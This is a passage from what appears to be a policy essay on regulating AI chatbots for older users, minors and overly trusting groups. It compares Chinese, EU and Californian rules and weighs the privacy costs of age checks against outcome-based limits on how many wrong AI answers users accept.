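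Critics can object that age is a crude measure of risk. A careful 17-year-old may need less protection than a careless adult, and the experiments on age don't show that older adults accept more wrong answers than younger ones. This objection is much stronger for older people than for children. The law doesn't test each child's judgement before limiting what children can sign, buy and consent to, because individual tests would be expensive and unreliable. But lawmakers don't usually treat a 70-year-old as less competent than a 40-year-old.

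Protection can also be paternalistic, overriding people's choices for their own good. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports that the December 2025 draft of China's rules would have banned services that simulate family relationships for older users. A widow who wanted a chatbot to talk to her like a grandson could not have had one, even if she fully understood what it was. The final text drops the ban and relies on guidance and warnings, which leave the decision to her.

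Supporters of stronger rules can answer that a manipulated choice isn't free. In *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法》施行 “机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026), a *Legal Daily* (法治日报) interview about companion robots, the law professor Zhang Li argues for a higher standard of protection for minors and older people, and says companies should not exploit users' illness or age to get them to make unreasonable purchases. These concerns are a good reason to ban such exploitation, as the EU does, but not to keep the product from every older person.

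董 and 汪 (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the Chinese rules define vulnerable people too narrowly and should also consider mental state. Doing so would reflect risk better than considering age alone, since a depressed 30-year-old may need more help than a healthy 75-year-old. But providers would need to collect or infer information about users' mental health, which is among the most sensitive data they could hold.

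Another objection is stigma. A warning shown only to people over 65 implies that the company considers them gullible, and their relatives and doctors may come to think so too. A provider can avoid much of this by offering the protective setting to everyone, perhaps as a choice between a quick mode and a careful one. But people who overestimate their own judgement may not choose the careful mode, so an optional safeguard could miss many of those who need it.

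Rules based on age also require a way to determine a user's age. 钟 tried several Chinese companion apps after the new rules took effect and found that users who said they were adults had to enter their name, identity number and an emergency contact's phone number. If one user in ten is a minor, such a check collects personal details from nine adults for each minor it identifies. A leak could connect those adults' identities to very private conversations.

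Age checks can be less intrusive. An independent service could confirm that someone is over 18 without passing on their name, or a provider could check only users who ask for a romantic companion. California avoids a general check by imposing the extra duties only when an operator knows that a user is a minor. Under this rule, a child who lies about their age may get no reminders, and operators have little incentive to find out which users are minors.

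### A common result for every group

A regulator could require the same result for every major group of users and let the provider decide how to achieve it, rather than prescribing different safeguards. For example, it could set a limit on overreliance and test compliance separately for each language, age band and occupation. A provider that exceeded the limit among Spanish speakers could improve the model's Spanish, add links to sources or redesign its warnings. The regulator would not have to decide in advance that a population is too trusting.

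The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will require providers to document, where appropriate, how a system performs for the specific groups they intend it to be used on. In China, safety assessments must cover users' ages and the provider's measures to protect minors and older people. But neither law requires providers to measure how many wrong answers each group accepts. In 钟's article, the education professor Yao Rong argues that pop-ups and a minor mode don't by themselves show that a platform has met its responsibilities, because its design may still encourage dependence.

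A ceiling on the number of wrong answers people accept per 1,000 answers given would account for differences in accuracy, which a ceiling on the share of wrong answers accepted would ignore. Suppose the ceiling is 50 per 1,000. If the system is right 95% of the time and users accept 90% of its mistakes, they accept 45 and the provider passes. If it is right only 80% of the time in another language, the provider has to get users of that language to accept no more than a quarter of its mistakes, or make the system more accurate. The rule would therefore give providers a reason to improve the system as well as to warn its users.

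Any limit on how many of an AI's wrong answers people accept needs a matching minimum for how many of its right answers they accept. Otherwise a provider could pass by displaying a warning so alarming that hardly anyone believes the AI.

Group averages are also a weak test because they can hide the people most at risk. In the earlier model, trusting users accept 60% of wrong answers and wary users accept 20%. With the Ipsos shares of each type, Americans accept 29% on average and Indians 45%. If the rule capped the average at 35%, the provider would pass in the United States without doing anything, even though 23% of its users there accept most of the mistakes they see. In India, it could pass by giving everyone the warning, which would lower the average to 30%. The outcome rule would then have the same result as the country setting, and trusting Americans would still get no warning.

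A better test would limit the share of people in each group who accept more than half of the wrong answers they see. If the limit were 10%, the provider would fail in both countries until it reduced how often trusting users accept wrong answers. In the model, the warning would lower that rate from 60% to 40%, so giving it to trusting users in both countries would be enough to pass. This test costs more to run, because each participant has to see a fair number of wrong answers.

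Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a test wrongly fails a compliant provider 5% of the time, a provider that complies in all ten of its groups will fail at least one test about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Retesting each failed group with new participants would cut this to about 2.5%, but it would also give providers that break the rule a second chance to pass. Small groups would be hard to test. For ethnic groups, the regulator could rely on volunteers who explicitly consent to the use of their data.

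An outcome rule would suit uses where somebody can establish the right answer, such as medical diagnosis or tax advice. It would work poorly for companion chatbots, where there is often no right answer to accept. Fixed protections for children make more sense there, because the worry is dependence and manipulation, which acceptance rates don't measure. Even where an outcome rule works, equality and data protection law would limit how providers meet it. A provider that inferred users' ethnicity and slowed some of them down could break the law even if it met the ceiling.
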